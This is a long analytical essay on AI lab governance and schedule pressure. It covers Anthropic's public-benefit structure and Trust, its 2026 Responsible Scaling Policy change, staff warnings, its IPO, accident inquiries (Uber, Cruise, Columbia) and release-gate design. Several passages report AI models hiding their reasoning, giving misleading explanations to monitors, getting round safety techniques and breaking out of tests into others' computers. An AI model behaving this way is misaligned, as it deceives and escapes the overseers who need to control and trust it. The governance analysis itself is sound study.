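Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A director who votes to delay a profitable product therefore has a good legal defence, but a director could also decide that launching it serves humanity best.

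The founders added a second protection, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. On most other matters, the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes through a special share. Employees' class of shares lets them vote on a few matters.

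In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' main power is to choose directors, who can then replace executives. That might prevent years of recklessness, but it is a slow process when a tester needs another week.

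### What changed in February 2026

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023 and set out levels of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

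This promise applied regardless of what rivals were doing. Kroll and colleagues think a warning can change the outcome only if this kind of agreement is already in place.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one list of safeguards that the company plans to use regardless of its competitors, and a more demanding list that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company made three narrower promises that depend on its rivals.

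| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
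| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

For now, "highly capable" means that a model could squeeze two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay when it is level with several rivals and one of them is careless, which is when the pressure to hurry is likely to be strongest. Anthropic's executives can still choose to pause, but a reviewer who wants a pause has to persuade them, whereas under the old policy the reviewer could have pointed to a rule.

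The company must now also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining what dangers its models pose and whether the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide what it means for development and release. They normally inform the board and the Trust afterwards. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This check is sensible because that claim is a tempting excuse, but it works only if someone acknowledges that the decision depends on it.

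Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic may send them the report up to a week after sending it to the board, and asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving it. Their criticism could therefore arrive more than a month after the chief executive's decision. Anthropic hopes the outside review will be finished before the board sees the report, but hasn't promised this.

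### Why Anthropic did it, and why critics object

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all AI companies do. In its view, if it paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

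Anthropic (2026) also gave a more technical reason in its announcement. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards, but the results were often ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such a study ends, a more powerful model exists. Some of the safeguards in the old policy might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND has described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

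Anthropic admitted the problem. It could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it was bound to meet them, but that would have been less honest.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely still saw the change as a broken promise, and that some now think AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. Many expected Anthropic to keep making some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business. Mowshowitz thought The Wall Street Journal had oversimplified by blaming the change on competitive pressure, but wasn't wrong.

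Anthropic changed the policy openly and before the situation it feared had arisen, so it didn't skip a required pause. But a promise to pause is most useful when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one before facing a very expensive case. Anyone relying on the next version has to allow for its promises being withdrawn in the same way. By the end of May, Anthropic had issued three more versions, with the changes marked for readers.

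Anthropic's review of its old policy also supports binding rules. The company credits the policy with forcing it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, because staff had to treat important safeguards as requirements for launch. It turned these protections on in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. The new policy replaces some requirements with a "roadmap" of public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Anthropic expects that grading itself in public will have a similar effect, and it may, although a poor grade would not prevent a launch.

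The change fits Frimpong's idea of ethics suppression better than ethics washing, because the old rule altered what the company built and then became weaker as competition grew.

### Warnings from staff and outsiders

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had worked at the two companies for three years and thought both cared more about beating competitors than about safety, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon called the safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. Coxon also said researchers who saw the danger kept going because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

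*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post sympathetic to Coxon, says he worked at Anthropic for four months, while critics say six weeks. He gave up money by leaving before any of his shares had vested. But he was in a poor position to judge how the company decides on launches, because he was there only briefly and worked on pre-training, not on testing models before release.

Several people with more experience than Coxon agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he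 disagreed.

They disagreed about the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on making models more capable might be needed, while Amodei wanted to slow progress without halting training. Their agreement was about the race towards superintelligence, which could be dangerous even if a company tested its current products well. None of these people said that a particular model had been released without proper testing.

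On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February policy change. The center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so the criticism came from more than one faction. But few outsiders have probably seen how Anthropic reviews a model, so the number of signatures adds little to the evidence the organisers cited.

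That is fairly good evidence for the charge that Anthropic is racing. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, and as a claim that the business will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

Six days after the statement, Axios published the broadest account of staff opinion, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. In internal tests, these models had become difficult or impossible to control. Some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were.

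Two dozen sources is a lot, but Mills doesn't say how many of them described Anthropic. The sources feared a decision that executives had not yet made. The models were still unreleased when the article came out, which suggests that something was holding the companies back. It might have been review, fear of regulators, or memories of the summer, when both companies admitted that their models had broken out of tests and into other people's computers.

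Keeping a model private also protects people less than it seems to. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and other unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### When Anthropic held back

The best-known example of restraint came in April 2026, two months after Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model.

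In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Safety review seems to have worked here, since Anthropic identified a danger, limited access to the model, and built safeguards before a wider launch.

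But it was also a fairly easy test of Anthropic's principles. If rivals were on the trend line, waiting two months used up less than a third of the company's lead. The model still reached important customers, and the news that it was too dangerous for the public was excellent publicity. The decision shows that Anthropic will hold back a model when the company is ahead and the danger is easy to demonstrate. It is much less certain what Anthropic would do if it were behind and the danger were vaguer.

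As another example, Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pre-training a recent model to allow for more security work. A delay at that stage can be expensive, but it comes early enough to protect against dangers inside the company. Mills doesn't report which model was delayed or for how long, and a week would matter much less than three months. The spokesperson also said that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", which expresses willingness but is weaker than the old promise to pause.

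The decision that most visibly hurt Anthropic had little to do with safety review. In early 2026 it refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump then said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War named the company a supply-chain risk. By June, according to Fortune, the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other companies' models. Anthropic won most of its case in one court in August and lost in another in September.

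The Pentagon dispute shows that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up business for a principle, but not that they would accept the same losses because a tester felt uneasy about a model. The dispute was a public argument about how a customer could use the product, and the chief executive could see exactly what was at stake.

### What the stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its offering raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). By the end of the first day, investors valued the company at $1.75 trillion, or about 26 times its annualized third-quarter sales. Investors who pay that much expect a lot of growth. If news of a delayed model reduced the valuation by 5%, shareholders would lose $87.5 billion on paper, more than the offering raised.

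Outside shareholders can't easily punish the executives for such a delay, because the founders hold most of the ordinary votes and the Trust chooses most of the board. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public benefit status could make some investors discount the stock. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases, which suggests that the market may see a long safety review as a source of product delays.

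Staff may be more affected by the share price than the founders are. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). The value of most of their holdings therefore still depends on the later share price. A reviewer who asks for a delay may now see the effect on colleagues' savings the same day. If Mowshowitz is right that employees can help the founders overrule the Trust, some of the people who could remove a safeguard also have a financial interest in the share price.

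Contracts may put more commercial pressure on Anthropic than shareholders do. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. This adds to the pressure to release products, since a late one could cost Anthropic financing as well as sales. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, nearly 12 years of sales at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic has to grow fast to pay these bills, regardless of its shareholders' views on safety.

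The listing also reduced some of the pressure. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private share sale held alongside it. This included Google's purchase of about $10 billion in shares, which reduced the further financing Anthropic could request from Google from $20 billion to $10 billion. The company already had $131 billion before the listing and, by Mowshowitz's reading, a positive cash flow in the first half of the year. With that much money, Anthropic can survive a late launch, so it will be hard to justify skipping a test on the grounds that the company couldn't afford to wait.

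Investors also get information the public didn't have before. Anthropic warned them in a filing that its models increasingly do its safety research and have become better at getting round some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well the models behave "may decline as a result". Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Still, misleading investors about safety tests can expose a public company to legal trouble that the author of a blog post doesn't face.

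On the first day Anthropic's shares traded, Amodei said the company wouldn't let business or political pressure set the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). He told CNBC that AI had been moving at 60 miles an hour and could now go 200, and that Anthropic might choose to drive at 90 and use the rest of its capacity to build models properly. Even at 90, reviewers would have to work 50% faster than before.

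### Telling a strong culture from a well-presented one

Anthropic does well on open discussion, one part of safety culture that outsiders can see. Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for the biggest danger it faces, and his chief executive largely agreed with the man who had just quit. At many companies, a statement like Hubinger's would have ended a career. But a company can be frank about risk and still launch on schedule, so the other evidence has to come from its actions.

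A single delay is weak evidence of a strong safety culture. Suppose that review delays one launch in five at a company with a strong culture, and one in twenty at a company that mostly just presents itself well. Over ten launches, the first company has an 89% chance of at least one delay, but the second still has a 40% chance. Three or more delays would be much better evidence, because the first company has a 32% chance of that many and the second has about a 1% chance. Anthropic could publish the original planned date of every major launch, the actual date and the reason for any difference. Delays while a careless rival was level or ahead would be the strongest evidence, because the February policy doesn't require them.

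Outsiders can already check the roadmap. Anthropic has promised to report the goals it misses and to try not to weaken goals just because it can't meet them. If it quietly replaces hard goals with easy ones in the months before a big launch, outsiders should be able to tell by comparing the published versions.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI companies must slow down. Mowshowitz thinks the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and that Anthropic told investors most of the slowdown would have to happen across the industry. A company has reasons to stress different things to the public and to shareholders, but one that is serious about accepting delays should warn the people who will lose money from them.

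The most promising source of evidence is a group of outside evaluators to whom Anthropic granted permanent access in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Amodei had admitted that in the company's own reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He has since proposed requiring such access by law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Evaluators inside the company could see what no filing or resignation letter reveals, such as how many days testers had with the final model, which tests they dropped, and what happened after someone recommended a delay. Their access will be most useful if they can publish unfavorable findings without Anthropic's permission.

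## What accident inquiries found about schedule pressure

Official accident investigators can often get records and testimony that journalists and academics can't. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia in 2003, examined more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews, according to its *Executive Summary*. But inquiries examine only disasters, so they can't show how often a shortcut leads to one.

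### The death of Elaine Herzberg

The most relevant inquiry examined a fatal crash during a company's test of an AI system on public roads. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, whom the company called an operator, sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

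| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Sometimes a vehicle and sometimes an unknown object, either stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, stationary at first and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane, with room to steer round it |
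| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path, with no room to steer round it |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect her steady movement across the road. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The company knew people did this, since it trained its operators to watch for them.

When only very hard braking could prevent a crash, the software waited one second to check that the danger was real and to give the operator time to act, but it didn't sound an alert until the second was over. If the crash was unavoidable by then, it slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact. By a rough calculation, braking at the software's limit, starting 1.2 seconds before the crash, would have cut the speed at impact from 39 mph to about 20 if the brakes had come on quickly.

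Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because of false alarms. The worry was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Uber's records listed 37 crashes and other incidents involving cars in self-driving mode over the previous 18 months, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those followed unnecessary braking.

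The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off during tests because its radar and the radar of Uber's self-driving system could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

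Uber had a technical reason for each of these choices, but together they left the operator as the last protection. She had driven this route in self-driving mode 73 times. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the drive looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause but also pointed out that people are very poor at watching a machine that rarely fails.

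### One operator and no safety department

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record what the software did. It then gave both jobs to one person. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made the recording easier. This is the clearest sign of production pressure in the NTSB's report, because Uber gave up a safeguard to do more testing.

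According to Matousek, in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*, an Uber spokesperson said the second person had been there to collect feedback, not for safety. Even if that was the job, a colleague in the passenger seat would probably have objected to the operator watching a television show. The NTSB concluded that removing the second person took away a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do.

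Uber could also have caught the problem by reviewing its video recordings of operators, but supervisors rarely watched them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors found 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

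The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager who worked only on safety. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also in charge of safety. The same person was therefore responsible for running the tests and for deciding whether they were too dangerous. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn against this kind of arrangement in their theory of pay.

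The NTSB attributed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision to an "inadequate safety culture". It listed these failings as contributing causes, along with Arizona's lack of oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, probably while impaired by drugs. None of its 19 findings mentions a deadline.

### The chief executive's ride

The claims about deadlines come from journalists. Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in August 2017 and considered closing the self-driving programme. He planned to take a test ride in April 2018, and The New York Times reported that employees were anxious to impress him. Matousek, who summarises that report, adds that Uber's cars were struggling to average 13 miles between operator interventions, while those of its rival Waymo averaged more than 5,500 in California. Uber also planned to launch a self-driving service in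 Arizona by December 2018, according to Fortune (2018).

Matousek and Bort later reported in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that, according to employees and internal documents, the unit had turned off emergency braking partly to impress Khosrowshahi on what staff called "Dara's ride". Ryan Kelley, a former test driver, described intense pressure in December 2017 to log as many miles as possible without stopping for the bathroom. Uber fired him the following month. Kelley says it was because of his safety complaints, while Uber says he failed to report rolling through a stop sign, according to Business Insider's *Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture*.

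The reports about the ride are compatible with what Uber told the NTSB, because a car that brakes for shadows is both uncomfortable and unsafe. The 4brad post *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* also questions whether Uber "disabled" emergency braking, since the feature may never have worked well enough to use. But the post argues that such a rich company could easily have hired more drivers, so cutting to one operator made little sense unless Uber wanted a lot more testing within weeks.

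Khosrowshahi told employees that the reporting didn't truly reflect what had happened in the unit, but also admitted "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*. The account of the ride is believable because it rests on several employees and on documents, but it has less support than the NTSB's findings. Uber's records of when it changed the braking and when it scheduled the ride would be a good test of the account.

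Robbie Miller, a manager in testing operations, emailed seven executives and lawyers five days before the crash to warn that the software was dangerous and the operators poorly trained, according to The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. Fortune (2018) quotes his claim that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". That rate is far higher than the 37 incidents in 18 months, so he may have included minor damage or cars that people were driving. The executives had little time to respond, but the email shows that at least one manager had seen the weaknesses the NTSB later described.

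### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounds an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. The new software keeps a record of where an object has been, allows for people crossing anywhere, and brakes hard even when that can only make a crash less severe. In Uber's simulation, it detected Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

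Uber also found a way to keep Volvo's emergency braking on, partly by changing the frequency of its own radars. So it could have had this protection before the crash if it had given the work a higher priority.

Uber set up a safety department independent of the teams that develop and test the cars, and any employee can now ask for testing to stop. The NTSB thought such organisational changes might bring the most lasting benefit, but Uber did not expect to have its full safety management system in place until 2024.

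The pressure continued, though. In December 2018 Business Insider reported that most of the unit's senior leaders were still in charge, and that meeting minutes included an instruction for them "to demonstrate something very publicly in 2019". Ten current and former employees described a culture of fear. In an internal survey that October, however, 82% of the unit's staff said they could report safety concerns without retaliation, and 4% disagreed. The ten may have had unusually bad experiences, or some of their colleagues may not have trusted the survey.

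### Cruise

In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. The taxi hit the pedestrian too. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the taxi pulled over without detecting that it was dragging the pedestrian underneath (Fortune, 2024).

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, according to *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024). The lawyers found that Cruise had played, or tried to play, a video of the whole incident at its meetings with officials but had never told the officials about the dragging. According to Luu's notes on the report, internet problems stopped the full video from playing in three meetings.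 Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting reports that their car had caused the accident.

The lawyers did not find that Cruise had deliberately deceived regulators. According to Fortune (2024), they blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, bad coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a misunderstanding of the company's duty to be open. The speed of Cruise's expansion is not among these causes. That doesn't rule it out as a factor, because the lawyers were explaining how Cruise dealt with officials after the crash, not why it had put so many cars on the road. The case is therefore poor evidence about schedule pressure and better evidence about disclosure.

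### Columbia and the date for Node 2

The link between a deadline and a disaster is much better documented at NASA. The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing.

In 2001 the International Space Station was late and over budget, and NASA tried to reassure Congress by giving it a launch date of 19 February 2004 for Node 2, a section of the station. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later described "intense schedule pressure driven by an artificial requirement". Several NASA employees complained to the investigators about the pressure, according to SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*. A few months before Columbia's last flight, foam came off during another shuttle's launch and caused a significant debris strike. The board found that the goal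 of finishing Node 2 on time encouraged managers to keep flying anyway.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers who had seen film of the foam strike made three separate requests for the military to photograph the wing, but not through the official channel. Managers asked whether anyone had a formal requirement for the pictures, found none and cancelled the request. The engineers couldn't prove that they needed the pictures without knowing how bad the damage was. They had to show that the spacecraft was unsafe, although engineers normally have to show that it is safe.

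The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that managers' belief that foam could not seriously damage the shuttle, and the need to keep on schedule, outweighed the engineers' concerns. The two influences are hard to separate, because a manager who was sure the foam was harmless might have refused the engineers' request for pictures even with no deadline. The deadline probably mattered more in the earlier decision to keep flying, because grounding the shuttles to fix the foam could have delayed flights by months.

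The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended that NASA set a flight schedule that matched its resources and regularly check whether meeting its deadlines added risk. It also recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical standards, have the sole power to grant exceptions to them, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. The authority would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

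Separate funding matters because a manager with a deadline can pressure engineers by controlling their budget. But an independent group may know less about daily work, and people inside the programme may leave safety to it. Rasmussen would probably object for these reasons, but Columbia's managers were already responsible for both safety and the schedule, and that had not been enough.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986. NASA had flown nine shuttle missions the year before and wanted to reach 24 a year. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets advised waiting for warmer weather, because cold could stop the rubber seals from working. They had some data, unlike Columbia's engineers, who never got the data they wanted. NASA's managers challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it.

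In both cases, earlier flights had returned safely with the same kind of damage, so managers had come to accept it. Vaughan called this pattern the normalisation of deviance. A tight schedule can discourage people from stopping to ask why the damage keeps happening.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The closest similarities between these accidents and AI development are in how people make decisions. NASA's date was a promise to Congress, and Uber's staff reportedly prepared for a ride with their chief executive. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party for GPT-4o before it had tested the model for catastrophic harm. In each case other people expected the date to be met, so a delay would have been embarrassing as well as expensive. Ethics workers at technology companies have also had to prove that a product would do harm, much as Columbia's engineers did.

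The Tempe crash also resembles OpenAI's trouble with its agents in 2026. Uber's software detected that a collision was coming but relied on a distracted person to prevent it, and OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm but relied on someone to stop the training run. Both companies needed a safeguard that would work when nobody responded.

The comparison is weaker when a model causes harm gradually. Columbia left wreckage, which more than 25,000 people searched for, and Uber's car recorded its speed and position until the impact. When a chatbot flatters people for months, there is no single event to reconstruct, so an inquiry would need to compare large numbers of users. AI investigators do have the advantage of being able to run the same model thousands of times if the company keeps a copy. Break-ins by AI agents would be easier to investigate than flattery, since the agents' commands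 and the damage both leave records.

No US agency routinely investigates harm from chatbots or coding agents and publishes its findings, as the NTSB does for transport accidents. An investigator with the power to demand internal messages could, for example, establish how clearly OpenAI's staff had warned about the update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

However, investigators with legal powers still have to use them to ask about the schedule. The NTSB learned that Uber had put fewer operators in each car so it could run more cars, but its findings don't address who wanted the extra testing or by when. An AI inquiry should request the original launch date, every change to it and a list of the tests that staff dropped.

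Regular reports to a regulator could cover some of what accident inquiries miss. When the NTSB published its findings, only 16 developers of self-driving cars had sent the government a voluntary safety report, while 62 had permits to test in California. The reports varied widely in detail, and the government published no evaluation of them. The NTSB wanted the government to require the reports and check them. Required figures can also mislead. California made companies report how often their software handed control back to a person, and critics warned that a developer could improve its figure by letting the software continue in riskier situations.

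Accident inquiries may also be too slow for AI. The NTSB took 20 months to publish its report on the Tempe crash, and an AI company might replace its main model several times in that time. Findings about the old model's faults could be out of date, but a finding that the company had no safety department would still be useful.

An AI investigating body could also examine some uneventful launches, chosen at random, instead of studying only disasters. If their testing windows were just as short as those of the launches that went wrong, a short window would be a poor explanation for the failures. Finding that the harmful launches had much shorter windows would be stronger evidence that the schedule contributed than any single accident can provide.

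## Release gates: who decides, on what evidence and with how much time

After the Columbia disaster, investigators wanted people with no responsibility for the schedule to confirm that each shuttle was ready to launch. A release gate at an AI company has a similar purpose. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published rules for release decisions, and launches since 2025 have tested how well gates work under time pressure.

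### The four parts of a gate

Before anyone sees the results, a company should decide which ones would stop a launch. The UK government recommended this to AI developers in 2023 and advised them to be ready to pause if the promised safeguards weren't in place. People who get a bad result shortly before a launch can usually find a reason to dismiss it. A limit agreed in advance makes that harder, provided it is precise. "The filter must stop 98% of attacks" leaves less room for argument than "the filter must be effective". Managers who can't dispute the limit may still claim that the product is too minor or too experimental for the gate to apply.

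The person who decides whether to launch a product should be outside the product line, so that their pay, budget and promotion don't depend on the launch. Product leaders can still undermine that independence by choosing who gets the job, or by telling the decision-maker about a product too late to change it. If a launch goes ahead unless a reviewer objects, a reviewer who runs out of time has in effect approved it. Requiring a signature instead means that running out of time delays the launch, which gives the product team a reason to provide what the reviewer needs early.

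Testers also need a guaranteed minimum number of days. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares several companies' policies. These policies set out when tests take place, typically during training and before and after deployment, but that doesn't guarantee enough time for each test. Even with a guarantee, a product team can leave testers too little time by handing over an early version and then changing it, or by taking three days to set up their accounts. The minimum period should therefore start when testers can use a near-final version, and restart after an important change.

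Every company will sometimes need to break its release rules, for example to send out an urgent security fix. Someone should write down who allowed the exception, why, and when it expires. Otherwise the exception can become the new standard, as in Vaughan's account of the normalisation of deviance. The record is only useful if somebody outside the product team reads it and asks questions when exceptions rise from one a year to one a month.

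### Three lines of defence

Banks often divide the work of managing risk using a model called the three lines of defence. The people who build and sell a product are the first line and are responsible for its risks. Risk specialists are the second line. They set limits, and advise and challenge the product teams. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the first two are doing their jobs and reports to the board instead of the chief executive.

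In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, explained how these companies could adopt the model. He argued that it could reveal dangers nobody was responsible for managing and help a board oversee its executives. He has also argued that companies building the most advanced AI models need internal auditors, who could receive whistleblower complaints too.

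In this model an auditor would review past launches rather than approve or reject new ones. The auditor might pick ten and check whether testers got their promised days, whether anyone had signed the exceptions, and whether customers received the same product the testers had examined. An internal auditor could ask for the files needed for these checks, whereas an outside investigator would need legal powers to get them.

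Uber's self-driving unit had product staff but no safety department before its fatal crash. Google had specialists reviewing Bard, but by their manager's account they weren't supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead. Appointing specialists is therefore only a first step. A British parliamentary inquiry into banking concluded in 2013 that many banks had adopted the three lines of defence and gained a false sense of security from them. Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk staff lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money.

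### OpenAI's rules

The main rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

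OpenAI staff run automated tests on each model the framework covers and compare the scores with levels they set in advance. They summarise the results in one report and the planned safeguards in another. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different departments, studies both reports and can recommend release, further testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. The board can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until the company resolves safety concerns, as OpenAI (2025) told the organisers of an AI summit in Paris.

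OpenAI's leaders appoint the advisory group's members for a year at a time and choose its chair, so the group isn't really outside the product line. They can also decide without it, because the group can't "filibuster". This keeps it from blocking a product by never meeting, but it also means the group can't stop a launch by withholding approval. The board is more independent, but former directors have complained about what OpenAI's executives told them.

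The provisions for a written record are better. OpenAI promises to document the group's recommendation and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. It would therefore be hard for a chief executive to overrule the group without the staff finding out.

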